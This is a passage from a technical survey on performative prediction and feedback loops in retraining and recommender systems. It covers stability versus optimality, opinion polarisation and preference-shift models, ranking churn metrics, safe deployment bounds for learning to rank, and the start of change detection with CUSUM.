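In the example with mean 1 + sθ and a constant spread, retraining converges to the prediction with the lowest risk. Now suppose that s = 0.5 and that higher predictions make people's behaviour more erratic, so the data have standard deviation θ. Retraining still converges to 2, because the best prediction for given data depends only on the mean. At 2 the prediction is right on average, but the spread makes the risk ½ × 2² = 2. A prediction of 0.4 is 0.8 below the resulting mean, but its risk is ½(0.8²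 + 0.4²) = 0.4, the lowest possible. If the platform deployed 0.4 and then retrained, the new prediction would be 1.2, and later rounds would move it towards 2.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and can even be the worst choice. Suppose a platform promotes each video so that it goes viral with exactly the predicted probability θ. Then every θ is stable. With the loss (z − θ)², where z is 1 for a viral video and 0 otherwise, the risk is θ(1 − θ), which is highest at θ = 0.5. That prediction is perfectly calibrated, since half of the videos that receive it go viral, but a prediction of 0 or 1 would be right every time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a predictor can pass a much stricter test of calibration and still maximise the performative risk.

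To improve on a stable model, an operator has to find out how the data would change in response to a different model. Lee and Zrnic analyse a method that splits the population in two, deploys slightly different models to the halves and moves towards the one with the lower loss. In the example with erratic behaviour, predictions of 1.9 and 2.1 have risks of 1.81 and 2.21, so the method would lower the prediction, whereas retraining would leave it at 2. The guarantee requires the performative risk to be convex, which a convex loss does not ensure. The comparison also works only if the two halves don't influence each other. The bound on the extra loss grows with the number of parameters.

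### Strong reactions and environments with memory

Outcomes can change abruptly in response to predictions. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, mention schools in Wisconsin that help students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, so the actual chance jumps there. In a simple version, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. No stable model exists in this case, and retraining on the latest data makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Even when outcomes respond smoothly and a stable model exists, Farina and Perdomo report that finding it is PPAD-hard above the threshold, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

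Their remedy is to use a mixture, which chooses at random from several models. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that the models from any no-regret algorithm form a stable mixture, up to an error that vanishes over time. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. Since this guarantee holds for any data, it also covers data that react to the model, and the proof needs no limit on sensitivity. In the school example, retraining on all data so far brings the predictions ever closer to ½, which is the optimal prediction.

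A model can be stable in this sense and still predict very poorly. The theorem assumes bounded losses, which usually means limiting the parameters. If s = 1.5 and predictions must stay between 0 and 10, retraining raises the prediction to 10, where it stays. The mean of the data is then 16, so 10 is the best prediction allowed and the model is stable, but its prediction is 6 below the mean.

In many environments, the data also depend on earlier models. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a music platform, where listeners' behaviour depends on the whole history of recommendations. In one standard model of this dependence, the data move only part of the way towards D(θ) in each round. If they move a tenth of the way, retraining with s = 0.5 still converges to 2, but each round removes only 5% of the remaining distance instead of half. With s = 1.5 it still diverges, but by only 5% per round.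 Slow divergence is easy to miss because, in a one-round test, raising the prediction by 1 would raise the mean by just 0.15, which looks safely below the threshold.

Farina and Perdomo extend their theorem to any form of memory and to drift, but the guarantee becomes weaker because it compares the sequence of models with the best fixed model on the data that occurred. If the best prediction moves steadily from 0 to 10, the best fixed prediction is 5, which is wrong by 2.5 on average, so the models can match it and still track the drift poorly. The comparison also ignores that the fixed model would have produced different data.

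### Policies that change their own environment

In performative reinforcement learning, the deployed policy changes the rewards and the dynamics, so each round of retraining optimizes for the environment that the last policy created. The total reward is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair. Because a linear objective has no curvature, a tiny change in the rewards can make the best policy jump from one action to another. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit frequencies, as described in *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The penalty adds curvature, and repeated retraining can then converge to an approximately stable policy. A large λ makes convergence easier, but it also favours policies that spread their visits evenly, even when other policies earn more.

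*Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies several agents that learn separately but whose incentives all follow one shared function. The paper proves that a stable equilibrium exists if the environment is not too sensitive to the agents' policies. Two standard policy-gradient methods come close to such an equilibrium at some point during training, with an extra error that disappears as this sensitivity decreases. One of them, natural policy gradient, also converges to an equilibrium in the limit.

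Here too, a stable policy may not be optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy chooses it. Always choosing the same action would earn 1 per step. Under a policy that chooses at random, every action earns ¼, which gives retraining no basis for favoring one. The paper reports that repeated retraining started at this random policy and stayed there, while a new algorithm that accounts for the policy's effects found better policies.

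### Strong feedback in recommendation

For recommender systems, a convergence result that requires weak feedback may be of little use, because users mostly click on what the ranking shows them. Hardt replaces the requirement with a different assumption: part of the response must not depend on the model. For a video of quality q, let the average watching time be q + sθ, where θ is now the prediction for that video. Retraining with an added penalty δθ² gives

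θ_{t+1} = (q + sθ_t)/(1 + δ).

For positive s, retraining with the penalty converges whenever δ is larger than s − 1. With s = 1.5 and δ = 1, the prediction settles at 2q, which is below the resulting watching time of 4q but still ranks the videos correctly. Without a penalty, the performatively stable prediction is −2q, which would rank the worst videos first, so the stable model is not a sensible target when positive feedback is strong.

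Another option is to rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, since a ranking needs only their order. Hardt proves that the direction of the predictions then converges to that of the true qualities for any positive feedback, unless the two directions start exactly opposite. If clicks depend 90% on the ranking and 10% on quality, each round reduces the error (the tangent of half the angle between the two directions) to at most 90% of its previous value, so a tenfold reduction takes at most 22 rounds. At 99%, the bound rises to 230 rounds, and the qualities themselves may well change in that time.

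An operator can also estimate the strength of the feedback from three consecutive models. In the earlier table, the predictions for s = 1.5 rise by 1 and then by 1.5, and the ratio of these changes is s. Drift makes this estimate unreliable, because a model that follows a steady trend changes by the same amount in every round, which gives an estimate of s = 1 even if the model has no influence on its data. Hardt shows that if the outside changes repeat, as seasons do, retraining with a strong enough penalty settles into a repeating cycle instead of a single model.

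Retraining can settle on the wrong ranking when feedback differs between items. Suppose video A has quality 1 and feedback 0.5, while video B has quality 1.2 and no feedback. Without a penalty, retraining settles at 2 for A and 1.2 for B, so the worse video ranks first. Here only a penalty δ above 2 restores the right order. Most of Hardt's proofs assume unlimited data, though one covers a linear model trained by small gradient steps on a single observation per deployment. The ranking results require every kind of item to keep appearing in the data. Exposure bias can break this condition, because retraining cannot correct a mistake about a video that the policy no longer shows. Quality must also be independent of the model, which may not be true if recommendations change what users like.

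## Can a recommender system and its users settle into a stable but bad state?

If recommendations change what users like, the state of the retraining loop has to include users' tastes as well as the model's parameters. A Lyapunov function can prove that this larger system will reach an equilibrium and stay there, but it can do so even when the equilibrium is undesirable.

### One loop with three kinds of state

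In the model by De Pasquale and colleagues, users, the recommender and creators each have a state and an output, and they are connected through their outputs. A user's output is a response, such as a click or a viewing time, which the recommender uses to choose what to show next. Creators react to the exposure they get by changing what they make or by leaving. Clicks therefore lead to more of the same content, which can strengthen the taste behind the clicks. Similarly, exposure helps creators stay on the platform and gain more exposure.

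Most models hold part of this loop fixed so that the rest is simple enough to analyse. The simplest example from De Pasquale and colleagues has no content creators, and its recommender has access to each user's exact state.

### A certificate for polarisation

In that example, a platform recommends a single type of content, such as political news. A user's opinion x and an item's stance r both lie between 0 and 1, and

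x_next = (1 − α)x + αr,

where α, also between 0 and 1, is the strength of the content's influence. To keep users engaged, the platform matches their opinions: it shows r = 1 when x is above 0.5 and r = 0 otherwise.

For a user above 0.5, this gives 1 − x_next = (1 − α)(1 − x). So with V(x) = (1 − x)²,

V(x_next) = (1 − α)² V(x).

V is zero at x = 1, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. The upper half of the scale is the set where V is below 0.25, so it is forward invariant and every opinion in it converges to 1. The same argument with x² in place of V shows that every opinion in the lower half converges to 0.

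This certificate is as good as the one for the pole under u = −1.5x, and with α = 0.5 even the rate is the same. But it certifies polarisation. Two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite extremes, and small disturbances don't bring them back. With α = 0.1, a user at 1 would have to see seven items in a row with stance 0 to drop below 0.5, and the platform's rule would then take them to 0.

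### Adding random recommendations

De Pasquale and colleagues suggest that the platform sometimes show an item with a random stance, drawn evenly from 0 to 1. They write that opinions then fluctuate around intermediate values and remain bounded away from the extremes. In their illustration the probability ε of a random item is 0.2. While x is above 0.5, the average stance shown is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and

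E[x_next] = (1 − α)x + 0.9α.

The mean opinion moves toward 0.9 in the upper half and, by symmetry, toward 0.1 in the lower half, both close to the extremes. A long run of matching items can still push an opinion arbitrarily close to 1. Users can cross the middle, but if α is small, this takes an unlikely run of opposing items. With α = 0.1, an opinion in the upper half typically stays within about 0.05 of 0.9.

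In general the two targets are 1 − ε/2 and ε/2, which are 1 − ε apart. The two groups in the example start evenly spread over 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5, so their averages are 0.2 apart. With ε = 0.2, this gap grows to 0.8 unless many users cross the middle. To keep the gap from growing, about 80% of recommendations would have to be random.

De Pasquale and colleagues also ran 200 simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, measuring engagement as x times r. Polarisation and engagement both fell as ε rose. The long-run averages are easy to calculate for two groups of equal size if we ignore users who cross the middle.

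| What the platform shows | Where opinions settle | Average engagement | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching items | 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Matching items, 20% random | around 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.8 |
| Random items only | around 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Each user's starting opinion | where they started | 0.26 | 0.2 |
| r = 1 for everyone | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

In every row, the distance between the mean opinion and its target shrinks by the factor 1 − α per step, so convergence speed gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. The last row also shows a problem with the engagement measure, the product of x and r. It is largest at r = 1 for every user, including one whose opinion is 0.1, so matching users' opinions does not maximise it. A platform that did maximise it would eliminate the gap between the groups by moving everyone to the same extreme.

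De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that real engagement is more complicated, since people also engage with content that offends them. They expect a better trade-off from a ranking that guarantees each viewpoint some exposure and represents it with items the user is likely to value for other reasons.

Users also influence one another, so diversifying each person's feed may do little if they mostly talk to people who agree with them. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) models users and creators who influence one another through a network, and finds that balancing diversity with personalisation counteracts the formation of opinion clusters. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a large population and finds that some starting distributions of opinion polarise more easily than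 others. In the simulation, many content stances had little effect on opinions, but viral content was effective against polarisation.

### Interest that grows without limit

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, consider a user's interest μ in one item or category, which can be any number, positive for liking and negative for dislike. In their linear model, each showing changes it to

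μ_next = μ + kμ + b.

The feedback coefficient k determines how strongly present interest affects its own change, and b is a constant push. If k is not zero, the equilibrium is μ* = −b/k. Subtracting it from both sides gives μ_next − μ* = (1 + k)(μ − μ*), so after t showings

μ_t = μ* + (1 + k)^t (μ₀ − μ*).

Interest converges when |1 + k| < 1, which means k between −2 and 0. Otherwise:

- If k is above 0, interest runs away from the equilibrium, upwards if it started above and downwards if it started below.
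- If k is below −2, the user overreacts to each showing, and interest swings between liking and dislike ever more widely.
- If k is exactly 0, interest drifts by b each time, and if k is exactly −2, it alternates between two values.

The uncontrolled pole is the case k = 1 and b = 0. Even with k = 0.1, an interest of 1 grows to 17 after 30 showings.

Jiang and colleagues call interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. When interest has a limited range, this means approaching an end of the range, so the slide of opinions towards 1 also counts. They prove that randomly changing interest is weakly degenerate, meaning that it eventually exceeds any limit, if it always has some chance of rising when above a certain level and of falling when below it. Stable systems can also meet this condition. For example, the tilt of the pole x_next = 0.5x + w, with normally distributed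 gusts w, eventually exceeds any limit, although its mean square settles. Strong degeneracy, where interest goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't return, is therefore more informative. To prove it, they also assume that the size of each change is bounded and that, far from zero, the average change points outwards by at least a fixed amount.

Jiang and colleagues simulated a recommender that showed five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click changed interest in an item by δ and a missing click changed it by −δ, with δ drawn for each item from −0.01 to 0.01. They state that interest in every item then goes to infinity, but this follows only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, high interest leads to clicks that lower it.

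The recommender that picked the items with the largest δ caused the fastest degeneration. The recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly was second, followed by two standard learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, which have to explore. Random recommendation was slowest. All except the random recommender soon narrowed to the five most strongly reinforced items. In this model, predicting a user's interests more accurately makes those interests degenerate faster. A little noise in the predictions sped up degeneration because it helped the recommender find items that reinforced themselves faster, but a lot of noise slowed it down.

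If interest in an item degenerates whenever the platform keeps showing it, the only complete remedy is to eventually stop showing it, which requires a steady supply of new items. When the catalogue grew linearly over time, interest no longer degenerated under UCB, Thompson sampling or random recommendation, but it still did under the two recommenders with perfect information.

### Preferences that turn towards an item

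Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, describe taste as a direction. A user's preferences p and each item q are vectors of length 1, with an entry for each attribute, such as a film's genre. The product p·q is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. After seeing q, the user's preferences become

p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1.

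A liked item therefore attracts the user's preferences and a disliked one repels them, an effect known as biased assimilation.

Suppose the platform shows the same item q every time. Each showing multiplies the part of p along q by 1 + η and leaves the part at right angles unchanged. The angle θ between p and q therefore satisfies

tan θ_next = tan θ/(1 + η).

For a user who starts within 90° of q, tan²θ is a Lyapunov function, and their preferences converge to q. With η = 0.1, a user who starts 60° away is 6° away after 30 showings. If a user starts more than 90° away, their preferences converge to the opposite of q.

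Dean and Morgenstern conclude that earning high ratings is almost trivial in this model. The platform can show any item the user mildly likes, because the user will come to love it. The total shortfall from perfect ratings stays bounded however long the platform does this, so good long-run ratings don't show that the original match was good. If the platform gives each user the item nearest their tastes, users with somewhat different tastes converge on the same item. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety mode collapse.

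Another proposed objective is to keep preferences close to their starting direction p₀. Always showing the nearest item fails unless that item equals p₀, but a random mix can work. Take two items in a plane, 30° to either side of p₀, each shown half of the time. On average, each showing multiplies the component of p along p₀ by 1 + 0.75η and the component across it by 1 + 0.25η, so the direction of p moves towards p₀. If the items are 60° to either side, the two factors swap, and the user drifts away from p₀ until they like one item as much as they dislike the other. An evenly balanced feed can therefore preserve a taste or polarise it, depending on how far apart the items are.

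For larger sets of items, Dean and Morgenstern give an efficient test of whether some mix of the items makes p₀ attracting. Their proof of convergence assumes that the user's sensitivity fades over time, as η/(t + s), and that the platform knows p₀ or can infer it from ratings. The bound on the squared sine of the angle, about 30(s + 2)/(s + 1 + t), is also weak at first, because it exceeds 1 until t is nearly 29 times s. The model leaves out boredom, which would push users away from items they have seen too often.

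### A recommender that learns from users it is changing

So far the recommender has mostly been given the user's tastes. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), it learns them with a linear bandit, an algorithm that predicts a user's response as a linear function of an item's attributes and updates the prediction after each recommendation. The user's preferences ψ move a little towards every item shown, whether or not the user likes it, but the bandit computes its estimate θ as if ψ were fixed. The recommender shows the item with attributes w_k with probability proportional to exp(a w_k·θ). It chooses uniformly at random when a = 0, and almost always shows the item it predicts the user will like most when a is large.

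The updates on both sides shrink roughly as 1/t, so random effects average out and the pair follows a deterministic system in the long run. At an equilibrium, θ and ψ are equal, and both equal the average of the items weighted by how often the recommender shows them. For two items at +1 and −1, the equilibria are the solutions of

y = tanh(ay).

If a is at most 1, the only solution is y = 0, so the user ends up neutral wherever they started. For a = 2 there are three solutions, 0 and ±0.96.

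Lankireddy and colleagues state a theorem that every equilibrium is locally stable. The theorem is wrong for y = 0 when a is above 1. If the estimate leans slightly towards +1, by y, the average item shown leans further, by about ay, so the estimate's lean grows. The proof leaves out this effect of the estimate on the recommendations. The two outer equilibria are stable, and the user's early preferences and clicks determine which one the system reaches.

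The paper's theorem on when only one equilibrium exists does hold, and in this example it gives exactly the condition a < 1. In a simulation with three items and two attributes, users with three different starting preferences converged to the same point at a = 7 and to different points at a = 8.

At each of these equilibria, the estimate matches the user's preferences, so the only remaining errors are noise. A platform that monitored its prediction error would not detect a polarised state, because the user's tastes have moved to fit what the recommender shows.

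With several users, the recommender generalises from one to another, and the preferences of a person who rarely visits can come to match someone else's. Lankireddy and colleagues simulated three users, two of whom had nearly identical attributes. When one of these two made only 2% of the visits, that user's long-run preferences became the same as the frequent visitor's. When each made 49% of the visits, the recommender distinguished between them and their preferences diverged.

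### Harm from items the platform never shows

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study a platform that never recommends harmful items. A user can still ignore the recommendations and find such an item elsewhere. The probability of a harmful choice is

(1 − probability of a click) × (share of harmful items among choices made elsewhere).

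If users' tastes are fixed, the platform can affect only the probability of a click, so the policy that gets the most clicks also causes the least harm. Including a penalty for harm in the platform's objective then doesn't change which policy is best, however large the penalty.

This stops being true when tastes change. In the model, a user's profile moves towards the items they choose and back towards an inherent profile u₀. Someone who clicks on a permitted action film may come to like films close to the violent ones the platform doesn't show. The long-run profile is a weighted average of u₀ and the chosen items, and those choices depend on the profile.

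Chee and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if the item vectors v are short enough. They add that rescaling can always achieve this, by shrinking v and enlarging u₀ by the same factor. It can't, because the condition implies

‖v‖ · ‖u₀‖ < (α_NH + β)/(5ndα_H),

and rescaling leaves the left-hand side unchanged. Here n is the number of items, d the number of attributes, α_H and α_NH the pull of harmful and other items, and β the pull of u₀. With the values in their experiments, the right-hand side is about 0.0004. A user who met this condition would start out almost indifferent between all items. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so real tastes may still have a single long-run profile, but the theorem doesn't rule out several.

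The experiments used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, with 100 films and 100 users in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if the IMDb parents' guide rated it "Severe" in any category. The user profiles came from real ratings, but the model generated all reactions to the recommendations. The table gives long-run probabilities per step for two of the genres.

| Policy | Click, sci-fi | Harm, sci-fi | Click, fantasy | Harm, fantasy |
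|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts for changing tastes | 81% | 3.7% | 65% | 3.4% |
| Alternates between fitting and waiting | 74% | 5.5% | 66% | 3.4% |
| Assumes fixed tastes | 75% | 5.4% | 60% | 4.0% |
| Random | 39% | 12.9% | 22% | 8.2% |

The alternating policy resembles retraining. It finds the best recommendations for the current profile, lets the profile settle, and repeats. Each round treats tastes as fixed, so the penalty for harm again has no effect. Chee and colleagues prove that the result can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum. The policy that accounts for changing tastes got more clicks and caused less harm than the others in four of the five genres. In the fifth, fantasy, the alternating policy caused the same amount of harm and got slightly more clicks.

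Random recommendation was the worst policy here, although it was the safest in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues. Users here ignore most random items and make their own choices, some of which are harmful. Whether variety protects users depends on what they can do in the model when they dislike a recommendation.

### When users leave

The population can change even if individual users don't. One simulation by De Pasquale and colleagues starts with 495 users in group 1 and 505 in group 2, and ends with one group reduced to a small fraction. Users leave when they get no recommendation, which happens with probability 60% in group 1 and 50% in group 2. A newcomer replaces each user who leaves, and belongs to group 1 with probability p, that group's current share of the population.

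If every user faces this risk in every round, the expected share follows

p_next = p − 0.1p(1 − p).

Group 1's share p drops from 49.5% to 26% after 10 rounds and 4% after 30. Because p falls at every value between 0 and 1, it is itself a Lyapunov function for the state without group 1. With a ten-point difference in how often the platform serves the two groups, group 1 would eventually disappear even if it started at 90%.

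### Which equilibrium, and for whom

Some researchers treat stability as a design aim. Dean and Morgenstern want recommendations that leave preferences unchanged, because they regard shifting preferences as a form of manipulation. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) also aims to limit opinion drift, in a model where users can decline recommended content. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that fairness measures can stabilise relations between users and creators and improve a platform's performance over time.

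But the same property can also lock users in. If a mix of items makes p₀ an attractor, it also pulls back a user whose tastes have changed for reasons unrelated to the recommender, such as a friend or a book. The starting point may not be worth preserving either, since earlier recommendations may have produced it.

A weaker kind of stability avoids some of this. In the opinion model, a platform that always shows r = x leaves every opinion where it is. Each opinion is then stable but not asymptotically stable, like the pole under u = −x, so the platform doesn't undo changes that come from elsewhere. The drawback is that it doesn't correct anything, including existing polarisation.

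A designer could instead put all the goals into one cost and minimise it. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) shows that the weights then determine whether the problem makes sense at all. The cost it studies rewards recommendations that match users' opinions and penalises polarisation, among other things. If the weights make the cost lose its positivity, an optimal policy may not be stable, or may not exist. For a small example, measure an opinion x from a neutral point at 0, let it take any value, and let the cost per step be

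x² + r² − 2sxr,

where s is the weight on matching. With s = 1 the cost is (x − r)², so showing users their own opinions costs nothing, and the optimal policy leaves extreme opinions where they are. With s above 1, the cost falls without limit as opinions become more extreme, and no optimal policy exists.

The designer also has to decide whose losses count. In another example by De Pasquale and colleagues, two groups of 100 users prefer creator 1, a group of 10 prefers creator 2, and a third creator appeals to almost nobody. Each creator is likely to leave if their share of recommendations is below 10%. The values below are the average utility per user, on a scale from 0 to 1.

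| State | Group 1 (100 users) | Group 2 (100 users) | Group 3 (10 users) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite creator | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 189 |
| Creator 2 has left | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 182 |
| Creator 2 gets 15% of recommendations | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 178 |

The state in the first row doesn't last, because creator 2 gets only 5% of the recommendations and stays with a probability of about 0.5%. To keep creator 2, the platform can show their work to some of group 2, who like it moderately. A rule that guarantees every creator 15% would also force the platform to promote creator 3, which would lower the total to about 150. De Pasquale and colleagues therefore suggest setting each creator's minimum in proportion to how much users value their work.

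They describe the loss to the larger groups as modest, and it is modest per person. But total utility is higher after creator 2 leaves. The 10 users in group 3 then lose 0.7 each, or 7 in total, while keeping creator 2 would reduce group 2's total utility by more than 7. A platform that maximises total utility would therefore let creator 2 leave, even if it planned far ahead and knew the dynamics exactly. Preferring the third row means giving extra weight to the users in group 3.

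## How do operators keep rankings steady and notice that conditions have changed?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that actions change gradually with the state. A ranking policy does not meet this condition, because it sorts items by score. If two items score 0.501 and 0.500, and retraining adds 0.002 to the lower score, the items swap places.

Suppose users always look at the first item but look at the second only 25% of the time. If the two items swap places, the one that moves up gets four times as much attention as before. The jump is equally large however close their scores are, so attention as a function of score has no Lipschitz constant. The extra attention brings extra clicks, which enter the next round of training and can make a chance lead last.

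One remedy is to randomise the order. With two items, the platform can put the item with score s ahead of the item with score s′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(s − s′)/T)).

The temperature T sets how random the order is. For longer lists, the Plackett–Luce model fills one position at a time, drawing from the remaining items with probability proportional to exp(s/T). The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of randomising in the example.

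| Temperature T | Shift in the chance of coming first after the 0.002 change | Chance that an item scoring 0.2 less comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sorting) | 100 percentage points | 0% |
| 0.01 | 5 points | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 points | 12% |
| 1 | 0.05 points | 45% |

T should therefore be large compared with the noise in the scores and small compared with the differences that matter to users. Randomising can also change the order when a user reloads the page, even if no score has changed. The platform can avoid this by making one random draw per user and reusing it. At T = 0.1, the change of 0.002 then swaps the two items for 0.5% of users, and the rest see the same order as before.

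### Measuring how much a list changes

The simplest measure is churn, which Prytula defines as the share of the top k items that were not in the previous top k. He describes a typical production limit of 0.2 for the top ten, or two new items per refresh. Top-k Jaccard similarity divides the number of items that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Both measures ignore order within the top k.

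Rank-biased overlap takes order into account. It compares the first d items of both lists at every depth d and averages the shares they have in common, giving the most weight to small depths:

(1 − p) × the sum over d of p^(d−1) × (items shared in the first d)/d.

The usual value of p is 0.9. The table applies all three measures to the top ten of a long list.

| Change | Churn | Jaccard | Rank-biased overlap |
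|---|---|---|---|
| Items 9 and 10 swap | 0 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Items 1 and 2 swap | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| A new item replaces item 10 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| A new item replaces item 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Churn and Jaccard give the same value whether the list loses its first item or its tenth, though users are far more likely to notice the loss of the first.

### Fine-tuning a model to keep its order

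*FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model's recommendations change after altering 0.1% of the interactions in its training data and retraining it. On a music dataset with 1.3 million plays, the TiSASRec model's top tens before and after random deletions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.275, which corresponds to about four shared items out of ten.

Their method, FINEST, fine-tunes a trained model in three steps:

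1. Record the model's ranking for every training example.
2. In each round, pick a random 1% of the interactions and delete them, replace their items or insert new interactions before them.
3. Train the model to predict each user's next item from the altered data, with a penalty for departing from the recorded ranking.

Let i₁, i₂, … be the items in their recorded order and s(i) the model's current score for item i. The penalty is

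the sum of max(0, s(i_{k+1}) − s(i_k) + 0.1) for k from 1 to K − 1, plus
the sum of max(0, s(i_{k+K}) − s(i_k) + 0.1) for k from 1 to K.

The first sum keeps neighbours in the top K in order, and the second keeps the next K items below them. Both require a gap of 0.1, so FINEST removes near ties instead of smoothing the sort. For neighbours scoring 0.501 and 0.500, the penalty is 0.099 and disappears only when they are 0.1 apart. A change of 0.002 then can't swap them.

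The next table gives the top-ten Jaccard similarity on the music data. The targeted deletions come from CASPER, an algorithm that looks for the interactions with the most influence on others.

| Model | Random deletions, original | Random deletions, FINEST | Targeted deletions, original | Targeted deletions, FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.659 | 0.200 | 0.519 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.482 | 0.316 | 0.476 |
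| LSTM | 0.269 | 0.590 | 0.172 | 0.335 |

None of the five other fine-tuning methods exceeded 0.380 in any of these tests. Accuracy did not fall, and with BERT4Rec the item a user chose next was among the top ten 34.3% of the time, up from 31.8%. Most of the gain in similarity comes from the ranking penalty, which keeps the model's rankings close to their old order. When Oh and colleagues removed the penalty, BERT4Rec's similarity under targeted deletions fell from 0.476 to 0.366, whereas removing the simulated alterations lowered it only to 0.435.

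The experiments alter the training data but leave users' behaviour unchanged. If users' tastes change, the recorded ranking is out of date, and the penalty keeps the model close to it. A model that never changed its lists would score perfectly on all of these measures.

### Deploying a policy only if the logs support it

Before showing users a new ranking, an operator also needs to know whether it is better than the old one. Counterfactual learning to rank estimates this from clicks made under the old policy. *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) assumes that the probability of a click is the probability that the user looks at a position times the probability that the item there is relevant.

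Let ρ₀(d) and ρ(d) be the probabilities that users look at item d under the old and new policies. The estimate of clicks per query under the new policy, Û, is calculated by weighting each logged click by ρ(d)/ρ₀(d). In the simulations, users look at the item in position k with probability 1/k², so they look at the fifth item 4% of the time. If the new policy moves that item to the top, each logged click on it counts 25 times. The estimate is right on average, but a few accidental clicks can distort it badly.

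Gupta and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true number of clicks per query U satisfies

U ≥ Û − √( (Z/N) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D ).

N is the number of logged queries, and Z is the average number of items a user looks at, which was 1.46 in the simulations. D measures how differently the two policies distribute attention, and equals 1 if they distribute it identically.

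Suppose the old policy gets 0.30 clicks per query, the estimate for the new one is 0.36, D is 4 and δ is 0.05. With 10,000 logged queries, the penalty is 0.105, so the lower bound is 0.255 and the operator keeps the old policy. With 100,000 queries, the penalty falls to 0.033, which raises the bound to 0.327, and the operator can deploy the new policy.

Earlier methods used such bounds to choose between two finished policies. Gupta and colleagues instead train the new policy to maximise the bound, which keeps it close to the old policy while data are scarce. Training on the bound weakens the guarantee somewhat, because the final check should use data not used in training, as with sampling tests of certificates.

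In tests with simulated clicks on three public search datasets, the method matched the old policy's quality after about 125, 350 and 400 logged queries, whereas the standard estimate without a penalty needed about 1,100, 10,000 and 11,000. With plenty of data, the two methods performed almost equally well. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that this approach "almost completely alleviates" the risk of making a production system worse. However, the simulated users behaved exactly as the bound assumes.

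After a shift, the bound is valid only if users still send the same mix of queries, look at each position as often as before and find the same items relevant. If they don't, the 0.327 in the example describes last season's users, and collecting more of last season's logs would make the operator more confident in that figure without making it apply to current users.

In *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024) tested an extreme case in which simulated users mostly clicked on irrelevant items. A newer version of the bound failed completely. Its penalty shrinks as the amount of click data, N, grows, so more misleading clicks made the ranking worse at every confidence level tested.

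Their alternative, proximal ranking policy optimization, stops rewarding changes to the ranking beyond a set limit. Each position has the weight 1/log₂(position + 1), a standard discount in search. The training objective stops rewarding a higher placement once the item's weight exceeds, say, 1.15 times its weight under the old policy, so moving an item from eighth to above fifth earns no more reward than moving it to fifth. With fixed limits, the largest losses under misleading clicks were about 12%, 10% and 20% on the three datasets.

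Gupta and colleagues call this safety unconditional. It holds whatever users want, because a ranking that distributes attention almost as the old policy did can't get a very different number of relevant clicks. But the new policy is only safe relative to the old one, which may itself have become bad. In their main experiments, the limits also widen as data accumulate, which gradually removes the protection.

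Operators can also set an explicit allowance for the shift. *InvEvolve* (2026), which designs policies for restocking inventory, accepts a candidate only if its advantage in replayed logs exceeds the largest expected mismatch between replay and deployment. In the ranking example, the new policy's lower bound is 0.027 above the old policy's result, so the decision to deploy still holds under any shift that reduces the advantage by less than that. Someone has to choose the allowance before the shift happens, as with the pole's error margin.

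### How quickly can anyone notice a change?

Retraining can keep up with slow drift, but after an abrupt change an operator may want to stop the current policy immediately. That requires a detector that reacts fast and rarely raises a false alarm. The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for quality control in factories.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give its modern form. Let f₀ be the distribution of the observations before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. Starting from W = 0, each observation X updates

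W_new = max(0, W + log(f₁(X)/f₀(X))).

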